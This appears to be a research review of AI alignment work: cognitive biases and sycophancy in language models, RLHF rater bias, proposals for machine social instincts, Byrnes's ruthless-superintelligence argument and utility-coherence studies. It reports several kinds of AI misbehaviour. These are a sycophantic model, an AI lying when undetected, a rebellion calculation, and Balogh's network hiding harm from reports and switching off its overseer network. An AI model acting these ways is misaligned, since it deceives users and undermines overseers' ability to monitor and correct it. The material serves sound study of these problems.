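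A system that learns people's biases can exploit them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) models a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Five features of each video relate to what a viewer enjoys, such as its genre, and five play on the viewer's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. Two versions of the system had full information about the viewer and differed only in their goals. The first chose videos to maximize the chance that the viewer would watch to the end. Viewers finished about 77% of them but would have been better off doing something else, with an average reward of about −2.4. The second chose the videos viewers would enjoy most. Viewers finished only about 46% of these, but their average reward was about +3.

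### Biases in language models

Language models learn from the writing of people who have these biases. For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. In one example, a person reads that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates last year, then guesses the state's population. The answer is more than 20 million, so a guess in the hundreds of thousands suggests anchoring. On average, the models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. Larger models were often less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, but made models up to 8.8% more likely to blame behavior on a person's character instead of the circumstances.

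Some of these answers may not be mistakes. In another example, a player can take 100 coins for certain or gamble on an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, and Knipper and colleagues count the safe choice as biased. But under expected utility theory, a person can care less about each additional coin. Someone who needs exactly 100 coins for the bus home can take the safe option without being inconsistent.

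Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of each question that differed only in an irrelevant detail. For example, one version might ask what share of a budget to spend on a project, while the other first asks whether to spend more than 74%. Kraishan gave 30 pairs, covering six biases, to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. A score of 1 meant the detail moved the answer across the whole scale in the direction it moves people, and −1 meant it moved the answer just as far the other way.

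Anchoring scored 0.16 on average, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and appeared in every model. Framing scored −0.34, meaning the models shifted in the opposite direction from people, who are more willing to gamble when an outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain. The models also leaned against the human pattern on three other biases, but each had only five questions, so chance could explain those results. A model with a reversed framing effect is neither human-like nor rational, because irrelevant wording still changes its answer, and someone who tested only for the human bias would miss this.

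Kraishan also found that models did not become less biased when they reasoned before answering, and that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases. But no model reasoned at great length, and GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens (pieces of text) whatever its limit. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. So reasoning may help with some tasks, but we can't assume that a model that thinks for longer is less biased. When Kraishan told models to repeat every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell slightly on all five anchoring questions, though this could be chance.

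### Pretraining and feedback

If models acquire biases in pretraining, developers may need to change the pretraining text, whereas biases acquired later might be easier to remove. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where biases come from by swapping finetuning data between two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model separately on its own set of example instructions and answers and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases each time.

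The resulting models resembled others with the same pretraining more than others trained on the same instructions. On a measure of how well groups separate, with a maximum of 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap considerably. Versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. Later training can still change how strongly a bias shows. One measure of how far prior beliefs distort T5's judgment of arguments rose from about zero after pretraining to 0.50 in the finetuned version. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier studies in which instruction training sometimes strengthened framing effects.

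Training after pretraining seems to matter most for whether a model follows a misleading cue. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a misleading cue, such as a user who says "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 switched 11 times, and the version trained as an assistant switched about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the pretrained version switched at most 4% as often as the assistant.

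Qwen was the exception, as its pretrained version gave in more often than its assistant version. Its developers had used earlier assistant models to select and write some of its pretraining data, which may explain the difference, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

Itzhak's and Gupta's results are compatible because pretraining seems to influence which judgment biases a model has, while assistant training seems to teach it to defer to cues in the conversation. But the effects of the two kinds of training are hard to separate completely. Developers usually build a reward model, which predicts what human raters will prefer, from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the reward model keeps some of the pretrained model's values, though enough data from raters can reduce this influence.

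### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when an honest answer would do neither. It shows how a bias in the people who rate answers can carry over into a model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined people's choices between pairs of answers in an Anthropic dataset. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The reward model trained on human choices also gave higher scores to truthful answers, so agreement and truthfulness conflict when a user is wrong.

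Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can amplify a slight preference for agreement. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from a reward model that learns from raters' comparisons of answers. In a simple version of their analysis, suppose a pretrained model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5. Further training then changes the odds to

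0.25 × 1.5^t

where t measures how hard training pushes the model toward high rewards. At t = 1, the model agrees 27% of the time. At t = 5, it agrees about 65% of the time, slightly more often than the raters themselves preferred agreement. A model that never agreed with false beliefs would start with odds of zero, and no amount of this training would change them.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. A cruder penalty on all agreement would make the model disagree with people who are right.

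Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta took up that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They graded the answers in three collections of human preferences and recorded whether each user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two answers were equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example. But the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right, which makes it less likely that raters simply reward flattery.

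Raters' preference for agreeable answers also depended on who they were and what they thought their task was. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, people voting on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Raters from five countries, in a dataset designed to capture diverse values, preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. So developers could reduce the problem by changing how they collect ratings.

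Sycophancy can also come from sources other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values such as empathy and supportiveness because they might lead an AI judge to reward agreement, then trained a small model with scoring rules based on them. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rules emphasized these values than when they played them down. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A designer who wants a machine to be considerate could therefore make it more sycophantic by accident.

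### Adjusting for biased raters

If developers knew when a rater was likely to be biased, they could give that rater's choice less weight. The usual model of how people choose between answers A and B makes this possible:

P(prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

r is the reward each answer deserves, and β is the rater's assumed rationality. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, a rater with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.1 picks it only 55% of the time, so the second rater's choice is weak evidence about which answer is better. Most systems use the same β for every choice.

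Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used a language model to estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered the rationality parameter β as that likelihood rose. They based the estimate on the chosen answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoided a common bias kept full weight.

They tested the method on a benchmark of 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.7% after ordinary training on the raters' choices, and 67.6% after training with the adjustment. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

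The method worked only for biases that the judging model could recognize. Where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, performance was over 80 percentage points better than with ordinary training. Where it was close to guessing, the adjustment made almost no difference. Horter and colleagues also used a small number of labeled examples to correct the judge and adjust its settings. Real raters may be harder to correct than the simulated ones, which always chose either the best available answer or one that reflected a known bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may all make the same error, so developers can't find biased choices just by checking whether raters disagree.

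Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the adjustment, because the judging model supplies the normative assumptions when it classifies choices as expressing what people want or as mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the adjustment on the grounds that it overrules those preferences only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

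### Whether machines should copy people

Horter and colleagues cite work by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that modeling people's systematic errors can lead to better inferences about what they want than assuming they are rational. But a machine can account for the way wording sways people without being swayed by it. Sharing our biases might make a machine more predictable, since people would know which errors to look for. However, Kraishan's reversed framing effect suggests that current models don't reliably share those biases.

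When a machine shares a human bias, people may fail to notice the error. A doctor who sees "asthma" on a patient's chart may give too little weight to later signs of heart failure. If the same word anchors the model, asking it for a second opinion will make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that developers should not train AI to match observed human behavior before releasing it. The people developers observe are rarely a representative sample, and more data from the same kinds of people does not correct this. Rodemann and colleagues also think people are fairly good at stating principles of rational choice but bad at following them. They would therefore align systems with explicit principles and use observations of people to adjust systems after release.

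This would keep a rater's tiredness or love of flattery out of the goal, but it relies on people to write good principles. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, so even principles of consistency can be controversial. Such principles also give little guidance on what to want. Someone still has to decide whether the hospital should treat the sickest patients first or those who have waited longest, and observing people is one way to learn what they care about.

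None of this requires the machine to be irrational. In the online discussion *AGI will know*, one writer argued that a perfectly rational AI would find people so exasperating that it would look down on them. Another replied that exasperation is a human emotion, and that a calculator works just as well when its user has an irrational plan. A third thought it was irrational to be bad at getting what one wants, but not to want complicated things. A patient who would rather wait a month for a familiar doctor has a complicated preference, which the hospital's assistant can follow as it is, but a patient who refuses an operation described as having a 10% death rate and would accept it if told the survival rate was 90% needs help understanding the choice.

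Comparing an assistant to a calculator is reassuring partly because a calculator is given an exact sum and can only solve it. An assistant has to infer what people want, and it could also act on their behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from people who pursue their own preferences badly. For example, a patient who wants to get well but keeps missing appointments might be healthier if the assistant made every medical decision. But the patient may also want to make those decisions, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture self-determination.

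## Proposals to give machines social feelings, 2022 to 2026

A machine that shared people's biases would mostly share their mistakes, but several researchers think people are safe to live with because they also feel compassion, pride and a wish for approval. The robots Man and Damasio imagined would care about people only if designers linked the robots' feelings to those of others. Later writers have tried to explain how such a link works in humans, whether a machine could have one, and how it might fail.

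### Whether niceness is an accident

In 2022 Nate Soares, who had helped to define the shutdown problem, argued that we should not expect machines to become nice just because niceness was useful to our ancestors. Kinder people had more children, presumably because they found allies more easily. But an agent can win allies without caring about them, for example by earning a reputation for honesty or letting others inspect how it thinks. Evolution happened to give humans a tendency to adopt some of one another's goals, but training might give a machine a different way to win allies.

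Even a machine that adopted other people's goals might not seem kind to us. Human kindness involves many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating we resent. Soares pointed out that power corrupts people and suggested that something slightly different might corrupt a machine, so nobody would know to guard against it.

He also suspected that empathy depends on how human brains work. People may understand others with the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, which could easily make imagining someone's pain painful. A machine might use separate processes to understand itself and others, and so predict suffering accurately without being affected by it.

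Soares worried that a machine reflecting on its own inconsistencies might lose whatever kindness it had left. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant notices that it is considerate to patients at the front desk but not to those on the phone. A person who noticed this might try to be kinder on the phone, but the assistant might instead stop being kind at the desk.

One reader, who had reviewed research on how people acquire values during their lives, agreed that niceness would not appear by default but thought designers could build it without repeating its evolution if they knew how the mechanism works, much as an engineer can copy a bird's wing without breeding birds. If empathy requires using the same machinery to understand oneself and others, designers can build that in. The reader also expected an agent that already valued altruism to avoid changes that would destroy it, for the same reason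 a paperclip maximizer would protect its goal. But this helps only if the agent values altruism firmly enough before it starts to reflect, which the reader conceded would be hard to ensure.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism because it follows from learning to predict rewards. An animal that has learned traps hurt might feel some of the same alarm when it sees another animal caught in one. Byrnes disagreed in *Against empathy-by-default*. He thinks being hurt and watching someone else get hurt are not very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to things that do resemble each other, such as tofu and feta. If he is right, designers who want empathy will have to build it deliberately.

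### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes has spent years trying to work out what developers would have to build to give machines social feelings. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) divides the brain into a part that learns during a person's lifetime, which includes the cortex, and a part that steers the learning, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part contains innate drives that work like a reward function, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. *Social drives 1* (2025) treats social instincts as part of the same reward function.

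Byrnes proposes that a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus produce four kinds of social reward. The kind a person feels depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | Friend | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Other person's feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good and their pleasure feels bad |
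| Other person's feelings about oneself | Approval Reward: a wish to be liked and admired | Provocation Reward: a wish to pick fights |

Suppose a nurse is explaining a delay to a colleague she admires. Because they are paying attention to each other, the nurse's brain produces a reward when the colleague looks pleased and a penalty when the colleague looks annoyed. After many such conversations, just imagining the colleague's reaction has the same effect. Byrnes thinks this Approval Reward probably occurs thousands of times a day, often when nobody else is around. People can even try to live up to a cartoon character, whose approval they will never receive.

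According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts and plans, while the reward functions AI researchers normally use respond only to behavior and its results. If the people a nurse admires value honesty, for example, she will feel proud of telling the truth while she is still deciding what to say. Byrnes imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, which would give it no reason to follow them when unobserved.

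For example, suppose the hospital's assistant gains 3 units of reward by lying about the waiting list and loses 10 if it gets caught. With an ordinary reward function, it should lie whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. Now suppose the thought of lying also makes it imagine the managers' disappointment, which immediately subtracts 4 units. Lying would then leave the assistant worse off even if nobody could ever find out.

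Approval Reward could also explain why people don't guard their goals as the chess robot does. The robot preserves its goal of winning because doing so leads to more wins. Byrnes argues that people's preferences about their own desires come mostly from imagining which desires their friends and idols would admire, so someone whose friends admire open-mindedness may be glad to have a change of heart. He thinks the same mechanism makes it seem natural to stop helping someone in a particular way if they dislike it. A machine that found this natural would be easier to correct.

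Much of this is speculative. Neuroscientists have not identified the groups of cells that the theory requires. One reader objected that a wish for approval can explain why people follow norms but not why they started punishing those who break them. Byrnes answered that punishment could begin as anger at someone who gets in the way. Once everybody knows that people get angry about what they dislike, a person can show off their values by getting angry at the right things. The reader found this plausible, though neither had evidence for it.

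### The argument that superintelligence would be ruthless

Byrnes works on social feelings because he expects machines without them to be dangerous. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, predicts that a superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefited it, and would not care who died, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this. The argument has four premises:

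- An AI that can run innovative companies for years or found new sciences must have some way of finding the rare actions that succeed, because random actions almost never would.
- Only two ways work in practice. The AI can search for actions that bring about the future it wants, which makes it a consequentialist agent, or it can imitate skilled people.
- Imitation cannot take an AI far enough beyond existing human knowledge to make it superintelligent.
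- Search is ruthless by default, and nobody yet knows how to make a powerful searching agent behave otherwise.

Byrnes considers search ruthless because it is meant to find whatever actions score highest. If the objective is to make a person happy, forcibly drugging that person may score very well. A penalty for lying can become a penalty for getting caught, because only detected lies are penalized.

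Byrnes does not think current language models are ruthless, because he believes they get nearly all their abilities from imitating human writing in pretraining, and most people are not ruthless. He expects superintelligence to come instead from a more brain-like kind of AI that learns by reinforcement. But he thinks extending language models far beyond human knowledge would require adding so much consequentialist search that the result would be ruthless too.

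Several readers doubted that search and imitation are the only routes to superintelligence. One suggested letting a model think for a long time, selecting its best and least ruthless work, and training it on that. Byrnes replied that some mistakes would get through, and that each round of training would make the model more confident in them. Another reader noted that people constantly learn from small surprises, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes's main defense was that he would probably have heard of any other promising route, because many people would be working on it. This defense is weak because people might combine methods he already knows in ways that fit neither category.

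The dispute over imitation centered on a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years sealed in a virtual world. The question is whether they would invent new sciences, as humans did after 30,000 BC. Byrnes thinks current models could not. They would need to keep updating themselves with new ideas, and something would have to determine which ideas were worth keeping. He argues that this requires an objective, and that over the centuries, what the models learned from the objective would far outweigh what they had learned from people.

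A reader objected that people invent things, so a good enough imitation of people would too. Byrnes answered that a model can learn to imitate Joe today and Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, without learning the process that turned one into the other. Another reader suggested that developers could keep training the model's character while it learned, so that the objective never fully controlled its behavior. The model might also judge new ideas by the values it already had, as people do. This reader thought the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" was above 50%, but was less confident about superintelligence.

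One reader pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so evidence that their abilities come mostly from pretraining may soon be out of date. Byrnes distinguishes how much computing power developers use for reinforcement learning from how much it changes the model. He argues that even if reinforcement learning used most of the computing power, what the model learned from people in pretraining could still matter a great deal.

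Byrnes said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a model by reinforcement alone, without any pretraining on human text, and it turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language after heavy reinforcement training, yet the model still behaved well. He might also be confused by a model that reached answers its pretrained version would almost never have produced.

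People are the obvious counterexample to the claim that search makes agents ruthless. They plan well enough to build civilizations, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, but attributes this to social instincts that evolution added. Nobody has worked out how to add them to a machine, and he doesn't consider people proof that it can be done, because the instincts might work only in someone who grows up with a human body in a human community.

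Some readers thought Byrnes had too high an opinion of people. One cited the First World War and factory farming as evidence that incentives, more than concern for others, make most people behave well. Byrnes asked this reader to imagine Alice, a retired nurse, alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. Alice could torture her daughter out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her, and nobody would know. He predicted that over 90% of people in Alice's place would comfort their daughter. The reader agreed that people care about one another, but thought the example relied on parental instinct and that concern for others is usually weak compared with other incentives. If the reader is right, a machine with ordinary human feelings might be kind to a few people and indifferent to the rest.

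One reader argued that ruthlessness also might not benefit an agent, because people are good at reading each other and someone who only pretended to care about friends would eventually lose them. Developers could detect pretence in an AI even better by watching everything it did and examining its internal workings. Byrnes replied that pretending is easy, since people switch effortlessly between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. He thinks most people find lying emotionally exhausting because they aren't sociopaths. He also warned that training an AI until signs of scheming inside it disappeared might only teach it to hide its thoughts.

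### How copied feelings could fail

Byrnes hopes designers could put versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into a brain-like AI and leave out the two rewards that concern enemies. In July 2026 he published a long account of the difficulties, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

Sympathy alone would not be enough, because an AI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes and following their norms. Byrnes thinks only this kind of pride can make a machine sincerely honest and helpful, but he finds its effects hard to predict, especially when combined with sympathy.

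The AI might also care about the wrong things. People seem to recognize one another partly through innate responses to faces, voices and ways of moving. They respond this way to family members and not to bacteria, but they differ over flies. An AI with badly chosen responses might care no more about humans than humans do about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Designers could use existing software to detect human faces and speech. Even then, an AI with human-like feelings might learn to avoid thinking about someone's suffering, as people often do, because it feels better not to.

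Another danger is that niceness depends on a balance of power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He can picture this because it could happen. A superintelligence might devise lies that nobody could detect, and then it might not picture getting caught. In the waiting-list example, the immediate penalty of 4 could shrink to nothing as discovery became less plausible, and the assistant would start lying again.

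Byrnes notes, however, that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he instead fears falling short of the honesty and correctness he takes pride in, even if no one would find out. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks remained fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for three decades. But introspection and one politician are weak evidence about an agent far more powerful than any human. Byrnes concludes only that some virtuous motives can survive a great imbalance of power, and that they will not arise automatically.

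The AI's desires about the future might also override its virtues. An AI that wants everyone to feel constant bliss, but also wants to respect social norms, might gradually shift those norms until people accepted being given heroin, without breaking any norm along the way. Byrnes no longer considers this inevitable, since an AI that valued people's norms could notice the pattern and object to it. He reasons that a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and a very strong one would overwhelm everything else, so some strength in between should work, though nobody knows what it is.

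Much therefore depends on what the AI comes to be proud of. Byrnes compares two ways that an imagined person, Bob, could become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine because people he admires are interested in it, or he might love the taste, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then be proud of resembling them. An AI that learned honesty in the first way would be seeking particular people's approval, and Byrnes fears that it would learn to seem honest, because people's reactions depend on how honest it seems. He prefers the second way. Designers would make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, hoping that it would become proud of finding and sharing the truth.

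His favorite plan is to build such an AI, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", and ask it how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every other plan he can think of seems worse to him.

One reader proposed making an AI averse to risk instead of nice, so that it would prefer a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes described a case where this would not help. The AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of getting everything it wants and a 50% chance of disaster. Or it can give people honest advice about stopping a rogue superintelligence, which leads to a good outcome if they follow it and the same disaster if they don't. If people are less than 50% likely to follow the advice, rebelling is less likely to end in disaster and has a better outcome if it succeeds, so even a very cautious AI should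 rebel. The reader thought a cautious AI could be paid to reduce the danger without trying to eliminate it. They disagreed about how likely cooperation was to work, and making an AI more cautious does not by itself change that likelihood.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, brought the idea of giving machines social feelings to a much wider audience. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He doubted that people could keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves by dominating them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

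Hinton repeated the proposal in his 2026 Gödel Lecture in Vienna. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), Hinton claims that an AI's capability and its care for people can be separated, and that a caring AI would be able to switch off its care but would not want to. Both claims agree with Bostrom, who held that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal and that agents have reason to keep the goals they have. The tendency to keep existing goals makes a paperclip maximizer hard to correct. In a caring machine, it would preserve the care along with any mistake in what the machine cared about.

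LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton was describing a simpler version of what LeCun himself had advocated for years. He wanted designers to build AI systems that could only pursue the objectives people gave them, within hardwired guardrails. He considered submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails, but also wanted simple ones such as not running people over. He compared them to the instincts evolution gave animals. In 2019 he had objected to reasoning about machines from evolved human drives, but he always thought designers could add good drives. Byrnes has argued that LeCun's design still has an unsolved alignment problem, because LeCun does not explain how to write an objective that produces real empathy.

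The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She called for human-centered AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Adults may not want a machine to make as many decisions for them as a mother makes for her baby, even if the machine loves them.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, gives a reason to think that good care would respect this. Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, he describes good caregivers as people who support someone's growing independence instead of aiming at a fixed result. He also argues that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business. An AI could therefore care intensely and still do harm. People who are looked after too thoroughly might also lose their own ability to care about things. The term "maternal instincts"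 does not specify which kind of mother designers should copy.

### Training a network to care

In November 2025, an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had started working on his proposal, and he answered, "Not really." Balogh took it up a year later but reversed the roles, arguing that somebody has to raise a machine to care before it can care for people as a mother does. Balogh's experiments use one small neural network, the "mother", to train another, the "child", and then remove the mother.

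The child network operates in a simple simulated world where people sometimes ask for water. It has two steps to serve each request. It can also ignore the request and work on its own task, which Balogh compares to a child's video game. The water may be poisoned, in which case the network must use one step to replace it.

Balogh fixes in advance what counts as harm. Helping someone or doing nothing harmful scores 1, missing a request scores 0.2, and poisoning someone scores 0. The child network learns to score each action by the worst harm that could follow if it chooses well afterwards. A veto then blocks every action that scores below 0.5. If all actions score below 0.5, the veto allows only the highest-scoring ones. The network then picks the remaining action with the highest predicted reward for itself.

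Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the network spent one step on its own task, nobody would be hurt immediately, but it would no longer have time to both replace the water and serve it. That action therefore scores 0.2, and only replacing the water passes the veto.

Balogh proves that a network cannot learn to care about people if neither its objective nor its other inputs depend on what happens to them, because reversing every label of harm and help would leave its training exactly the same. Balogh also shows why a penalty for causing harm may be inadequate. In Russell's coffee example, a large enough penalty always worked because the coffee was worth only 1, but a reward that can grow without limit will eventually exceed any fixed penalty. If the network gets 3 for helping and loses 100 for causing harm, it prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 103, whereas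 under the veto no reward is large enough to make it prefer harm.

In the main test, Balogh removed the mother network, introduced two new people and raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60. Across five runs, harm stayed at 0.0118 per step, the lowest level possible in that world. Balogh then mixed in a misleading signal that labeled every action harmless. The guarantee held when this signal made up 37.5% of the child's further training but failed within 27 updates at 40%.

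Another test that Balogh had preregistered did not pass. One of its criteria was impossible to meet, because it required less harm than the minimum possible in that world. But one of the five runs also caused avoidable harm, because the network had learned only the immediate effects of its actions and delayed until it was too late to help. When Balogh removed the veto, three of the five networks went on poisoning people although they scored poisoning correctly, like the amoralist, who judges correctly but does not act on the judgment.

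Balogh also gave the network a way to hide its actions. One version learned what was acceptable from reports of what had happened, and hiding always produced a report that all was well. This version hid its actions at almost every step, and actual harm rose to 22 times the unavoidable level while reported harm was zero. A version that learned from the people's actual condition caused only unavoidable harm. The two versions are a small-scale example of the difference Byrnes describes between wanting to behave well and wanting to be seen behaving well.

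A final experiment tested whether the network could keep its judgment while learning something new. Balogh added a second world, in which the network had to answer people without using a harmful word, and deliberately trained it to make harmful and harmless speech harder to tell apart. A program checked whether the network could still make every required judgment after each proposed change, and reduced or rejected the change if it could not. The protected networks completed all 270 speech tasks without using the harmful word. Of the three unprotected networks, one allowed harmful speech in 18 cases, and the other two blocked every possible action in some situations.

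These networks do not have maternal instincts in Hinton's sense, because their reward remains selfish and the veto prevents them from acting on it when someone would suffer. Balogh has no general result on whether a network would choose to keep the veto, so Hinton's claim that a caring machine would not want to stop caring remains untested. The veto does not protect the mother either. When the child could switch her off during training and its own task gave a reward of 6, compared with 3 for helping, it often switched her off in all five runs.

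The guarantees also require a correct model of the world and a complete list of the situations that matter, which fall into 27 kinds in the water world. The old judgments became unsafe when two people could ask for water at once, or when the supply was limited. A language model would first have to recognize from ordinary speech that someone needed help, and predict how each possible action would affect them. Balogh leaves open whether large models represent this information internally.

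## Whether more capable models act more consistently, 2023 to 2026

Byrnes expects a superintelligence to search ruthlessly for whatever serves its objective, and Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies. Both predictions are about systems that don't exist yet. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether existing AI systems become more consistent as they become more capable.

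### The hot mess survey

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they pursue conflicting goals and undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein called people "a hot mess" and suspected that intelligent machines would also be incoherent.

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein had volunteers list 60 machine learning models, living things, famous people and organizations. Five people ranked them all by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed set of goals could explain what each one does. None of the volunteers knew the hypothesis. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, summarizes the result as showing that the entities judged more intelligent were judged less coherent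 in every category.

The eleven acquaintances surveyed mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. A crow may also seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of what the crow is doing. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique of the later paper, argued that the question confused having one simple goal with not undermining one's own goals. An agent can have many complicated goals without undermining any of them. If coherence means having one simple goal, a thermostat is more coherent than Google, but that doesn't mean Google is bad at achieving its goals.

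Another reader pointed out that coherence in the survey's sense has little to do with danger. A nematode worm may be more coherent than a person, but an early civilization of orcas would be much safer living near worms than near people.

### Turning choices into a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a definition closer to decision theory. They asked whether a language model's choices fit a single utility function, and whether the fit improves as models become more capable.

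The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They put each question to a model 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

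They then looked for numbers that would explain these choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency from one answer to the next. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a new vaccine has an average utility of 2, a new library 1 and a kayak 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the vaccine over the library 84% of the time, the library over the kayak 84% of the time, and the vaccine over the kayak 98% of the time. A computer adjusts the numbers until they match the model's answers as closely as possible, and the researchers use them to predict choices they had set aside. If the model's preferences often ran in circles, no set of numbers would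 predict them well.

Mazeika and colleagues predicted GPT-4o's answers correctly 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of about 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, the pattern that makes an agent vulnerable to a money pump, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip settled each comparison.

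More capable models also followed expected utility theory more closely. Their rating of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average of their ratings for its possible results, weighted by probability. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

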